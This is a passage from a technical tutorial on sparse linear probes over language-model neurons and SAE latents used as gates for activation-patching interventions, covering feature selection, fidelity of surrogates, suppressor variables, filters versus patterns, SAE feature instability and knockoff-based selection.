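Someone who wants a five-line formula needs the best small set of features, which is much harder to compute. There are about 11.4 billion ways to choose three features out of 4,096, and no known method solves every such problem quickly.

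Gurnee and colleagues compared several ways to choose the k neurons. The quickest scores each neuron separately by the difference between its average values in the two classes and keeps the top k. Neurons can also be scored by the F-statistic, which compares the variation between the classes with the variation within them, or by mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's value reduces uncertainty about the label. A fourth method fits an L1 probe to all the candidates and keeps the k with the largest weights. For longer lists of neurons, they used *adaptive thresholding*, which repeatedly fits a probe and discards the neurons with the smallest weights. With every method, they then fitted a new logistic regression to the selected neurons.

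They also used an exact method from *Sparse Classification* (Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys, 2017). Ordinary fitting on any set of features finds the lowest loss that set can achieve. It also gives a slope, which the algorithm uses to calculate a lower bound on the loss of every other set. The algorithm then tries the set with the lowest bound, uses the result to tighten the bounds, and repeats until no remaining set could beat the best one found. This way, it can prove that a set is optimal without trying every set.

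In simulations with enough data, Bertsimas and colleagues found that the exact method recovered all the true features and no false ones, whereas the lasso recovered the true features but kept adding false ones. On gene data from 1,145 lung cancer patients, the lasso selected 171 of 14,858 genes. The exact method selected 50 with logistic regression and 30 with a linear support vector machine, with similar accuracy. If the same pattern held for a gate, more than two-thirds of the features selected with an L1 penalty could be unnecessary for predicting when to intervene.

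The difference is much smaller when predicting from neurons. Gurnee and colleagues tested the methods on over 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" outputs that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases found). The table gives the average F1 on fresh data, using the best layer for each property.

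| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of averages | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32 |
| Largest L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Exact method | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53 |

The simplest method is almost as good as the exact one and nearly 200 times faster. The randomly chosen neurons also do surprisingly well, although an earlier filter had limited the choice to the 1,024 neurons with the largest differences. Evidently a probe's list is only one of many short lists that can predict the same property.

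In this experiment, the exact method searched only the 50 neurons with the largest differences between class averages, so it could guarantee the best choice only among those. It often hit its one-minute time limit before finishing the proof. Filtering neurons this way can also discard useful features. Suppose neuron 1 equals the label plus noise, and neuron 2 equals the same noise alone. Neuron 2 has the same average in both classes, so the filter drops it, even though subtracting it from neuron 1 would recover the label perfectly.

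### Setting the threshold

A logistic probe outputs a probability, and the obvious threshold of 0.5 can work badly if one class is rare. In a simulation in *Optimizing Black-box Metrics with Adaptive Surrogates* (2020), where 10 per cent of cases were positive, logistic regression learned to classify every case as negative, and a gate that did the same would never intervene.

Gurnee and colleagues handled class imbalance by giving the two classes equal total weight in the loss. This makes "yes" outputs more common, but the outputs no longer match the true probabilities. In the Auto-Patch data, where 23 per cent of labels are "yes", balancing would multiply the odds of a "yes" by about 77/23, or 3.3, so a token with a true 23 per cent chance of benefiting from a patch would get an output of 0.5. This does no harm as long as the researcher chooses the threshold on held-out data and doesn't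 read 0.5 as an even chance.

A higher threshold usually improves a gate's precision and lowers its recall, but neither is the final goal. A better way to choose the threshold is to run the complete intervention on held-out questions at several thresholds and count the correct answers. One threshold should be low enough for the gate to fire on every token, which provides the always-patch comparison without a separate run. Because these questions are used to choose the threshold, the final test needs a third set.

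### Reading a gate by hand

Suppose the finished gate decides whether to patch a token, and has three latents and a threshold of 0.5:

s = 1.5·A − 4·B + 0.8·C − 2

Latent A is active when the hidden state encodes an entity from the second step of a two-step question. Latent B marks the start of a sentence. The meaning of latent C is unclear. All the numbers here are invented. Two tokens have the following values:

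| | First token: value | First token: contribution | Second token: value | Second token: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A (weight 1.5) | 2 | +3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent B (weight −4) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −4.0 |
| Latent C (weight 0.8) | 0.5 | +0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | | −2.0 | | −2.0 |
| Score | | 1.4 | | −6.0 |
| Probability | | 0.80 | | 0.002 |
| Decision | | patch | | don't patch |

The constant keeps the gate shut by default. On a token where all three latents are zero, the score is −2 and the probability is 0.12.

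On the first token, latent A is responsible for the decision. Without it the score would be −1.6 and the gate would stay shut, whereas without latent C the score would be 1.0, which is still enough to open the gate. With C at 0.5, A has to exceed about 1.07 to open the gate. If the same token also started a sentence, with B at 1, the score would drop to −2.6 and the gate wouldn't patch.

Latent B contributes −4 to the second token's score because the token starts a sentence, but the score would still be −2 without it, so the gate would stay shut either way. Latent B changes the decision only on tokens where A and C together contribute between 2 and 6.

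The weights also can't show how often each latent matters. B has the largest weight, but if it is active on only one token per question, it has no effect on the other tokens. It is therefore useful to list each latent's contributions over a sample of real tokens and count how often removing the latent would reverse the decision.

### Finding out what the selected features respond to

Two of the three latents in the invented gate were given meanings, but the meaning of a real feature has to be investigated separately. The case studies by Gurnee and colleagues show that a good score can easily mislead.

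Some single neurons were very specific. One was active on the word "return" in the programming language Go but not in other languages. Another responded to French text. When Gurnee and colleagues set individual neurons like these to zero, the model's predictions became worse in the matching context and hardly changed elsewhere. The effect depended heavily on model size. Removing one neuron increased the loss on French text by 8 per cent in the smallest model and by 0.2 per cent in the largest.

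Other features are spread over several neurons. The researchers compared the phrase "social security" with phrases that contain only one of the two words. Many single neurons separated these examples almost perfectly, but on a much larger body of text they also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Adding up three such neurons worked because they all responded to "social security" but each had its own set of unrelated triggers, so only that phrase gave a high total. A gate that relied on just one of the three would fire on many unrelated phrases, even though it would score well on the original examples.

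A probe may need several neurons even without this kind of overlap. A probe for athletes, for example, may need five because the model has separate neurons for different sports. Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking whether the neurons are active together, as with "social security", or one at a time, as with the athletes. This check isn't conclusive, because a concept such as "living female footballer" may combine three neurons that are each meaningful and all active at once.

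A neuron that seems to match one concept can also respond to other things. A neuron for the titles of scientific papers had an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activity. The rest came from section headings, which were so rare among the random negative examples that they barely affected the score. High recall with low precision suggests that a neuron responds to something broader than its label, while high precision with low recall suggests something narrower.

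Some properties, such as whether a factual statement is false, could not be detected accurately from a few neurons. Probes for false statements kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where accuracy reached 90 per cent. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the probe was detecting a general response to unexpected words rather than falsehood. If the benefit of a patch depends on something similarly spread across many neurons, the gate will be either inaccurate or not very sparse.

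### A real feature report

An informal 2026 experiment, by someone with a few weeks' experience of language models, gives an idea of what a list of latents looks like. It used a probe on Google's Gemma 2 2B that was meant to distinguish sentences about AI and computers from sentences about people and older technology. The experiment used 64 pairs of examples, one of which contrasted neural networks learning from data with students learning from textbooks.

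The experimenter recorded about 16,000 latents at the last token of each sentence, kept the 2,000 with the best F-statistics, and fitted an elastic net with five-fold cross-validation. Cross-validation chose the pure L1 penalty. The finished probe had 82 latents, 48 with positive weights and 34 with negative ones, and an accuracy of 88.5 per cent on validation data. These are some of the entries, with the labels shortened:

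| Rank | Latent | Weight | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10996 | +0.047 | innovation and technology |
| 2 | 1085 | +0.026 | software architecture |
| 5 | 10168 | −0.021 | "Blas" and "laser" |
| 8 | 11485 | −0.016 | fortune cookies and superstitions |
| 9 | 4432 | −0.016 | relationships and emotions |
| 11 | 3891 | −0.014 | technical processes |
| 12 | 6475 | +0.013 | artificial intelligence |
| 19 | 7895 | +0.009 | trains and railways |

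The first two entries make sense, but the latent for artificial intelligence ranks only twelfth, behind the one for fortune cookies. The latent for technical processes counts as evidence against a sentence being about AI and computers.

One possible reason is that the labels are wrong or incomplete. *EasySteer* (2025), which describes a steering toolkit, notes that labels for Gemma latents typically come from automated analysis. The "fortune cookies" latent may respond to something else that the negative examples have in common. Another possible reason is the token position. A latent for AI may no longer be active at the final token of a sentence that begins with "neural networks" and ends with "data".

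Chance is probably another part of the explanation. The reported accuracy, precision and recall match 23 correct answers on 26 test sentences, which would leave about 102 for training. With 82 adjustable weights, the probe could easily fit accidents of wording in so few sentences, and it did get every training sentence right. Getting 23 out of 26 right is also compatible with a true accuracy of about 71 to 96 per cent.

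The report is still useful because it gives the experimenter a specific suspicion to check. They can look up the sentences on which latent 11485 was active, delete it from the formula and see whether the accuracy changes, or refit the probe on new pairs and see whether the latent appears again. The probe as a whole is harder to summarise because the ten largest weights make up only 42 per cent of the total, so an explanation based on them leaves out most of the formula. This is one small experiment, and a better one might produce a shorter and more sensible list.

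### Replacing a gate or imitating it

One way to use a sparse probe is to train it on the original benefit labels and replace the existing opaque gate with it. The probe's formula then specifies exactly what triggers the intervention, and researchers can judge the probe by whether the model's answers improve.

The other is to keep the opaque gate and train the probe on its decisions. Such a probe is a *surrogate*. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, explains, the same fitting methods apply, with the opaque model's outputs in place of the true labels. A surrogate should reproduce the gate's mistakes as well as its successes, so its accuracy on the benefit labels is beside the point. What matters is its *fidelity*, the share of cases in which the two classifiers agree:

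fidelity = (number of cases where surrogate and gate give the same output) / (number of cases)

*Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) uses this definition of fidelity for classifiers. *ExplainReduce* (2025) instead defines fidelity as the average disagreement, so lower values are better.

Fidelity is easy to overrate when the gate nearly always gives the same answer. Suppose a gate outputs "yes" on 950 of 1,000 tokens, and compare two surrogates:

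| | Agrees on "yes" tokens | Agrees on "no" tokens | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate 1: always "yes" | 950 of 950 | 0 of 50 | 95% |
| Surrogate 2: three latents | 910 of 950 | 40 of 50 | 95% |

The first surrogate has no features, so it can't show why the gate leaves some tokens unpatched. The second identifies most of those tokens, but fidelity doesn't distinguish the two surrogates. The same problem applies to Auto-Patch, which patched all but one or two tokens per question.

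It is better to report agreement separately for the two outputs, or to combine the two rates into a score that is low if either rate is low. One such score is the *G-mean*, the square root of their product, which is 0 for the first surrogate and 0.88 for the second. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) reports the class balance alongside fidelity, so readers can at least calculate the fidelity of a constant answer.

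Fidelity also depends on which cases are used to calculate it, and high fidelity on one sample doesn't guarantee high fidelity on another. The Auto-Patch classifier output "yes" much more often in use than in testing, so a surrogate that always answered "no" would have a fidelity of about 83 per cent on the test samples and less than 10 per cent in use. The sample should therefore be collected while the gate is in use.

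If a sparse surrogate and a dense linear one both match the gate poorly, the gate probably depends on combinations of features that no weighted sum can express, and a longer list of features wouldn't fix the problem. In the earlier example of a kernel machine with two coordinates, the effect of one coordinate reverses depending on the other, so a linear surrogate can match at most three of the four stored points. If a sparse surrogate agrees with the gate on both kinds of token and under real conditions, the researcher has little reason to keep the opaque gate and can use the surrogate in its place.

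## What the weights of a sparse probe can and cannot mean

The weights of a sparse gate determine exactly when it fires, but they support fewer conclusions than people usually draw from them. Even if the gate is perfectly accurate and its training data are unlimited, the selected latents may not be the ones that carry the relevant information, and a latent with a positive weight may not be more active where the intervention helps.

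### Duplicate features

Suppose two latents always have the same value x. Their joint contribution to the score is w₁x + w₂x = (w₁ + w₂)x, so only the sum of the weights affects the gate's decisions. If the best sum is 1.2, the penalty alone decides how to split it:

| Weights | Sum of absolute values (L1) | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 0 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
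| 1.5 and −0.3 | 1.8 | 2.34 |

Every split without a negative weight has the same L1 penalty, so the lasso does not determine the split. The elastic net also penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest when the weights are equal, so it gives each latent a weight of 0.6.

In practice, the formula uses whichever of the tied latents comes first in the data file, even though that order is irrelevant. An algorithm that starts from zero and updates one weight at a time fully adjusts the first latent's weight before it reaches the second. Changing the second weight would then bring no improvement, so it stays at zero.

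Exact duplicates are rare, but near-duplicates cause much the same problem. If two latents have correlations of 0.40 and 0.39 with the label in a sample of 1,000 tokens, a fresh sample could easily reverse their order. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) discusses this problem for brain scans, where the features are small volumes of tissue called voxels. When two voxels carry the same signal, the lasso may choose between them arbitrarily.

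### When the lasso finds the right features

Suppose the label really does come from a weighted sum of a few features. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when the lasso for linear regression can identify those features, given enough data. Their answer is the *irrepresentable condition*. Let S be the set of relevant features. Predict each irrelevant feature xⱼ from the relevant ones by ordinary regression, and call the coefficients rⱼₖ. The condition is

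|Σₖ rⱼₖ · sign(wₖ)| < 1 for every irrelevant feature j, with k running over S

In matrix form, the condition is that every entry of C_NS · C_SS⁻¹ · sign(w_S) lies between −1 and 1, where C is the covariance matrix of the features, and S and N are the sets of relevant and irrelevant features. This means that the relevant features, combined according to the signs of their weights, must not predict any irrelevant feature too well. Except in the borderline case where an entry comes arbitrarily close to −1 or 1, the condition is necessary and sufficient for the lasso to select exactly the right features with the right signs as the amount of data grows.

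A small example shows how it can fail. Let x₁ be a latent for questions and x₂ a latent for company names, standardised and uncorrelated, each with a true weight of 1. Let x₃ be a latent for business trivia, with

x₃ = 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂ + noise

and a true weight of 0. The sum in the condition is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the lasso will select x₃ too.

The penalty itself causes the mistake. Using only x₁ and x₂, the lasso makes each weight too small by λ, which leaves an error of λx₁ + λx₂. The covariance of x₃ with this error is 0.6λ + 0.6λ = 1.2λ, which is the rate at which the loss falls as w₃ increases from zero. The penalty rises only at rate λ, so w₃ becomes positive. With λ = 0.2, the three weights are 0.71, 0.71 and 0.14. Reducing λ shrinks the false weight in proportion, but it reaches zero only at λ = 0. A very large λ is worse, because x₃ has the highest covariance with the label and is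 therefore the first feature to get a nonzero weight as λ decreases.

If x₂ had a true weight of −1, the sum would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and x₃ would be harmless. Refitting the selected features without a penalty also helps, because the refitted weight of x₃ goes to zero with enough data. An exact search for the best two features avoids the problem. This may be why the exact method didn't keep adding false features in the simulations of Bertsimas and colleagues, while the lasso did.

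Nobody can check the condition for a real gate, because that would require knowing the relevant features in advance. Those features may not even be well defined, since the benefit of a patch depends on everything the later layers do with it, and a short weighted sum of latents may not describe that.

### Features that only cancel noise

A different problem arises when a feature is useful for prediction but has no information about the label. Let s be the signal that the gate needs and n some unrelated variation, and suppose there are two features:

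x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

If x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is the signal and n is noise, then any linear score equals w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = w₁s + (w₁ + w₂)n. To recover s exactly, the probe needs w₁ = 1 and w₁ + w₂ = 0, so the weights are 1 and −1. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses this example to show that weights of equal magnitude don't mean equal information, since x₂ contains only noise.

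Statisticians call x₂ a *suppressor variable*. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need to adjust the reading for the patient's age. It then gives age a nonzero weight, although age alone does not predict the disease.

A sparsity penalty doesn't reliably remove suppressors. If s and n both have variance 1 and λ is 0.1, the lasso for linear regression gives x₁ and x₂ weights of 0.8 and −0.7. With the same λ and signal variance, it drops x₂ only if the noise variance is less than an eighth of the signal variance. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) makes the more general point that sparse weights can include suppressors because the best possible accuracy may require them. For example, if s is +1 or −1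 with equal probability and n follows a normal distribution with variance 1, a gate that reads only x₁ is right 84 per cent of the time, while one that reads both features is always right.

Choosing features by the difference between class averages would leave x₂ out, as in the earlier example with two neurons. Leaving it out makes the list of features easier to interpret but the gate less accurate.

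Even the sign of a weight can mislead. Suppose the features are instead

x₁ = 2s + n

x₂ = s + n

Subtracting the second from the first again gives s, so the best weights are still 1 and −1. Here x₂ is more active when the signal is higher, yet its weight is negative. Someone who sees only the weights can't tell this case from the previous one. This may be why the latent for technical processes had a negative weight in the earlier probe for sentences about AI and computers. Sentences about older technology are technical too, so the probe might have subtracted general technical content from its latent for innovation and technology.

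Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, explain geometrically that the weights must be perpendicular to the direction of the noise, which they call the distractor. If the distractor changes direction, the weights must turn with it. In two dimensions, changing the signal's direction affects only the weights' size and sign. If the noise has no particular direction, there is no distractor to cancel, and the smallest adequate weights point along the signal. Real data usually have both kinds of noise. In VGG16, an image classifier, Kindermans and colleagues found that a direction learned from the data captured more of the information in a neuron's input than the neuron's own weights did, which suggests that cancelling distractors is a large part of what those weights do.

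The formula still describes the gate correctly, since raising x₂ lowers the score and can prevent the intervention. But the weight doesn't establish that the intervention works less well where x₂ is high.

### Filters and patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), distinguish a linear model's *filter* from its *pattern*. The filter consists of the weights, which specify how to extract the signal from the features. The pattern describes how the features change as the signal changes. In their example, a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue needs the pattern, because the surgeon has to know where a function originates and would be badly misled by a voxel that only helps a decoder cancel noise.

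A covariance calculation turns a filter into a pattern. The pattern's entry for feature j is the covariance between that feature and the probe's score:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, s(x)) = Σₖ Cov(xⱼ, xₖ) · wₖ

or, for all features at once, a = Cov(x) · w. Some versions divide by the variance of the score, which only changes the scale. With a variance of 1 for both s and n, the two examples come out as follows:

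| Features | Covariance matrix | Filter | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = s + n, x₂ = n | (2, 1; 1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| x₁ = 2s + n, x₂ = s + n | (5, 3; 3, 2) | (1, −1) | (2, 1) |

The filters are identical, but the patterns correctly show that x₂ contains no signal in the first case and some in the second.

Other common measures of importance don't make this correction. The gradient of a linear probe's score is just its weights. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across the examples and measures how much worse the predictions become. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that permutation importance can be nonzero for a suppressor whose pattern entry is zero. This is reasonable for measuring what the gate depends on, since shuffling x₂ would make its decisions worse.

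The pattern of a sparse gate is usually not sparse, because every latent that correlates with the gate's score has a non-zero entry in the pattern, even if the gate has only five non-zero weights. This makes the pattern useful for finding substitutes: if forty latents carry the same information and the gate uses three of them, the pattern also includes the other thirty-seven.

Likewise, the pattern can't show which latents the gate reads. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) points out that the pattern depends on the weights only through the model's predictions. With two identical latents, the weights (1.2, 0), (0, 1.2) and (0.6, 0.6) all give the same pattern. Rudin's objection to the linear model of COMPAS, in which race appeared to matter because it correlated with the score, therefore applies to the pattern too. One needs the filter to find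 out what triggers the intervention. The pattern better shows what else is happening in the hidden state when the intervention fires.

### A measurement on 150 probes

Filters and patterns can differ a lot in language models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) first had a model answer a question step by step and saved the hidden state at each token it generated. They then asked the same question with an instruction to answer directly, and replaced the last hidden state of the prompt with one of the saved states. They labeled the saved state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. This is close to a benefit label but, like the second rule in the Auto-Patch paper, it doesn't compare the patched answer with the unpatched one.

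They trained linear probes to predict the label for 25 tasks, three layers and two models, which makes 150 probes. At the main layer, the average AUROC was 0.84 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. They then compared each probe's weights with its pattern, using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones:

| Median cosine | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
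|---|---|---|
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Pattern and difference of class averages | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights, least similar pair of folds | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Pattern, least similar pair of folds | 0.99 | 0.99 |

For the last two rows, they trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two versions that differed most. The weights differed between these versions, but the pattern was nearly the same. Any two of the five training sets share three-quarters of their questions, so the weights would probably differ more between probes trained on independent samples.

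The second row agrees with the theory. Least-squares weights satisfy Cov(x) · w = Cov(x, y), and with a yes/no label y the right-hand side is proportional to the difference between the class averages. Logistic regression behaves similarly. For a well-fitted dense probe, subtracting the class averages therefore gives the pattern Cov(x) · w, up to scale, without training the probe. With a sparse probe this works only for the selected features, because the other entries of the pattern depend on how those features correlate with the selected ones.

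The low cosines in the first row reflect differences in scale between coordinates as well as noise cancellation. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained the probes on standardised coordinates but compared the vectors in the original units, where each weight is divided by its coordinate's standard deviation. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and the probe gives them equal standardised weights. In the original units, the weights are (1, 0.1) and the pattern is (1, 10). Their cosine is only 0.2, although there is no shared noise to cancel. A few coordinates with large variance could also make the pattern look very stable. Repeating the comparison in standardised units would separate the effect of scale from that of noise cancellation.

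These were also dense probes. The theory applies to sparse probes too, but the size of the gap could be quite different. The list of features a sparse probe selects would probably be less stable if many of the features are near-duplicates.

A stable difference between classes isn't necessarily a good direction for an intervention. Mehrafarin and Konstas rotated the hidden state towards a direction built from the recovering and failed states of the same question, which raised LLaMA's average accuracy from 46 to 85 per cent. Those directions require labels that depend on the correct answer. When they averaged the directions over all questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46 per cent. The discussion of intervention experiments below includes a theorem about how probe coefficients relate to the effects of changing features.

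### Sparse in which basis?

Whether a probe counts as sparse depends on the features used to describe the hidden state. Rotating the coordinates replaces x with Rx, where R is a matrix that preserves lengths and angles. If the weights become Rw, every score stays the same:

(Rw)·(Rx) = w·x

Rotating the hidden-state coordinates doesn't change a ridge penalty, because rotation preserves the sum of squared weights. A dense ridge probe fitted to the rotated coordinates therefore makes exactly the same predictions as one fitted to the originals, provided the coordinates are not rescaled before fitting.

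Rotating the hidden-state coordinates can change a probe's L1 penalty. If a gate reads only one of 4,096 coordinates, with a weight of 1, a suitable rotation spreads that weight evenly, so that every coordinate has a weight of 1/64 or −1/64. The gate makes the same decisions, but its formula now has 4,096 terms instead of one, and its L1 penalty is 64 times as large. An L1 probe fitted to the rotated coordinates would be unlikely to find this gate.

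Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against the *feature fallacy*, Jörn Diedrichsen's term for taking a model's success as evidence for the particular features it uses, even though other features spanning the same space would have done equally well. They discuss models that predict brain activity, but the warning also applies to dense probes, whose accuracy is no evidence that the hidden state's coordinates are meaningful units.

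A sparse probe's success is somewhat better evidence, because the probe would fail after most rotations. Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the best single neurons beat the best random mixtures suggests that the neuron basis isn't arbitrary. The comparison is harder for SAE latents. There are more latents than coordinates, and the ReLU sets many of them to zero, so moving from coordinates to latents isn't a rotation and can change what a linear probe can compute. SAE training also influences which latents are available.

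### Latents that split or absorb one another

A larger SAE often divides a concept that a smaller one covers with a single latent, which is called *feature splitting*. Where the smaller SAE has a latent for companies, the larger one might have separate latents for banks, airlines and software firms. A gate for companies would then need one term with the first SAE and several with the second, although the hidden states are the same. The length of a gate's formula therefore depends partly on the size of the SAE.

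*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Suppose the hidden state represents "company" by a direction c and "Amazon" by a perpendicular direction m, both of length 1, so that a token about Amazon contains c + m. An SAE with one latent for each direction reconstructs this token with both latents at 1, so its L1 penalty is proportional to 2. If the Amazon latent points along c + m instead, it can reconstruct the token equally well by itself, with a value of about 1.41. Training favours this because the penalty is lower. The company latent then activates on other companies but not on Amazon.

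A gate that reads only the company latent therefore misses Amazon. Given enough examples, the probe may add the Amazon latent with a positive weight. This second term only covers the case that the first one misses, but a reader could easily conclude that the intervention helps especially with questions about Amazon.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, note that a probe's weights may point in a different direction from the change a concept makes to the hidden state, because this detects the concept more accurately. Absorption can produce a similar mismatch within a single latent, between the encoder weights that detect a concept and the decoder direction that represents it. In the example, the company latent's decoder column can still be c, but its encoder must respond to c and not to c + m. The encoder weights c − m do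 this, since their product with c is 1 and with c + m is 0. The decoder direction then looks like a pure company feature, even though the latent ignores one company. Anyone interpreting a gate should therefore check which tokens activate the latent instead of relying on its decoder direction.

More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens, and the smaller runs often had less absorption than the largest.

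### Different seeds, different latents

An SAE starts training from random numbers, so a different seed can produce different latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the same GPT-2 hidden states, changing only the seed. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original latent's decoder direction.

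On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs, but many latents reappeared nearly every time, while a smaller, unstable group hardly ever did. The unstable latents were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones. Removing unstable latents also did much less damage to the SAE's reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many.

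Automatically generated labels give some indication of which latents are unstable. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of the labels for unstable latents and 11.3 per cent of those for stable ones. The latent labelled "Blas" and "laser" in the earlier Gemma probe looks like an unstable substring latent, though nobody has tested it.

The unstable latents aren't pure noise. As a group, they span a *subspace*, the set of all directions that combinations of them can produce, and this subspace is similar from one seed to the next. This can happen even when the individual directions change. In a four-dimensional space, for example, one can choose two sets of four perpendicular directions so that no direction in one set has a cosine above 0.5 with any direction in the other. By the 0.7 rule, no direction reappears, but both sets span the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced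 the effect with artificial data, where SAEs recovered the right subspace but not the individual features used to build it.

Fewer latents match under a stricter criterion. For SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, Ghosh and colleagues compared smaller training runs with one on 500 million tokens. Only 2 per cent of latents matched strictly after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million. They also prove that two runs will recover the same latents given enough data, but only if training approaches the best solution and that solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. The reproducible subspaces suggest that the uniqueness condition fails for at least some latents.

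Yet single-latent probes were about as accurate with the small training runs as with the large one. These probes may have used some of the few latents that matched, but two SAEs can give similar probe accuracy without having similar latents overall.

A statement such as "latent 310 triggers the intervention" applies only to one particular SAE. Gates built on two SAEs can still be compared without matching their latents one by one. One way is to run both gates on the same tokens and count how often they agree. Another is to express each gate in the hidden state's coordinates. While the selected latents are active, a gate's score depends on the hidden state h only through its dot product with one vector, the weighted sum of those latents' encoder rows. Two gates with similar vectors therefore respond similarly to small changes in h.

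### Stability selection

The simplest way to find out whether a probe's list of selected features depends on the training sample is to refit the probe on other samples. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2010) fits a lasso to each of many random halves of the data and keeps the features that appear in more than a chosen share π of the fits. For a token-level gate, the halves should contain whole questions, because tokens from the same question aren't independent.

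Under certain assumptions, the expected number of irrelevant features on the final list is at most

q² / ((2π − 1) · p)

where p is the number of candidate features and q is the average number selected in each fit. With 16,384 latents, 50 selected per fit and a threshold of 0.9, this is 2,500/(0.8 · 16,384), or about 0.19. The list would very probably contain no irrelevant latents at all.

Duplicates can make the procedure discard useful latents. If two latents are interchangeable, each may appear in only about half of the fits and fall below the threshold, even though every fit contains one of them. A reader who sees neither might conclude that the information they carry doesn't matter.

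The procedure can also keep an irrelevant feature. In the business trivia example, the lasso would select x₃ in almost every half of a large dataset, because the mistake comes from the correlations, not from chance. The bound doesn't cover this case because it relies on the assumption that all irrelevant features are equally likely to be selected. Resampling also leaves the SAE unchanged, so a latent could score 100 per cent and still have no counterpart in an SAE trained with another seed. The bootstrap tests on "hallucination neurons", covered below, address a related question about a published sparse probe.

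### Knockoffs

*Model-X knockoffs* compare each feature with an artificial control. For every feature, the researcher generates a fake copy, the knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other features but no information about the label beyond what the real features provide. An L1 probe is then fitted to the real and fake features together. Each feature gets the score

Wⱼ = |weight of feature j| − |weight of its knockoff|

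If a feature is irrelevant, Wⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with scores below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant features have scores above t. The method selects features above the smallest t for which

(1 + number with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

This keeps the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of irrelevant features among those selected, at or below q.

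Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to SAE latents from Pythia-70M, a small language model. The task was to classify 4,096 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Of the SAE's 32,768 latents, he kept the 512 with the highest average activity. With q = 0.1, the method selected 129 of them, so by the formula at most 11 had scores at least as far below zero as the selection threshold is above it.

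Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents carry information relevant to the task and the rest are noise or spurious. The claim about the rest doesn't follow, because the method limits false selections but not missed ones, so a latent can carry information and still not be selected. He also treats latents with negative scores as misleading, but irrelevant features would be expected to get some negative scores by chance.

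The guarantee depends on generating the knockoffs from the correct distribution of the features. Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, which is symmetric and continuous, but latents are never negative and often exactly zero. A normal approximation might work well enough, but the study doesn't test whether it does. The study also uses only one random set of knockoffs, one layer and one task, and reports the classifier's accuracy, 77.4 per cent, only on training data.

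Even perfect knockoffs would have limits. The method tests whether a feature adds information about the label *given all the other features*. If two features are exact duplicates, neither adds information when the other is included, so both count as irrelevant. A suppressor does add information. In the example with x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, knowing x₂ helps to extract s from x₁, so selecting x₂ would be a correct discovery. Knockoffs can therefore reduce chance selections in a gate's list of features without making its weights any easier to interpret as a pattern. A list of 129 latents is also still far too long to read as a formula.

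### Reporting groups

If the data can't distinguish between several latents, it is more accurate to report them together. A researcher can cluster latents whose values are highly correlated and let the probe select whole clusters. The *group lasso* does this with the penalty

λ · Σ_g √(size of g) · √(sum of squared weights in g)

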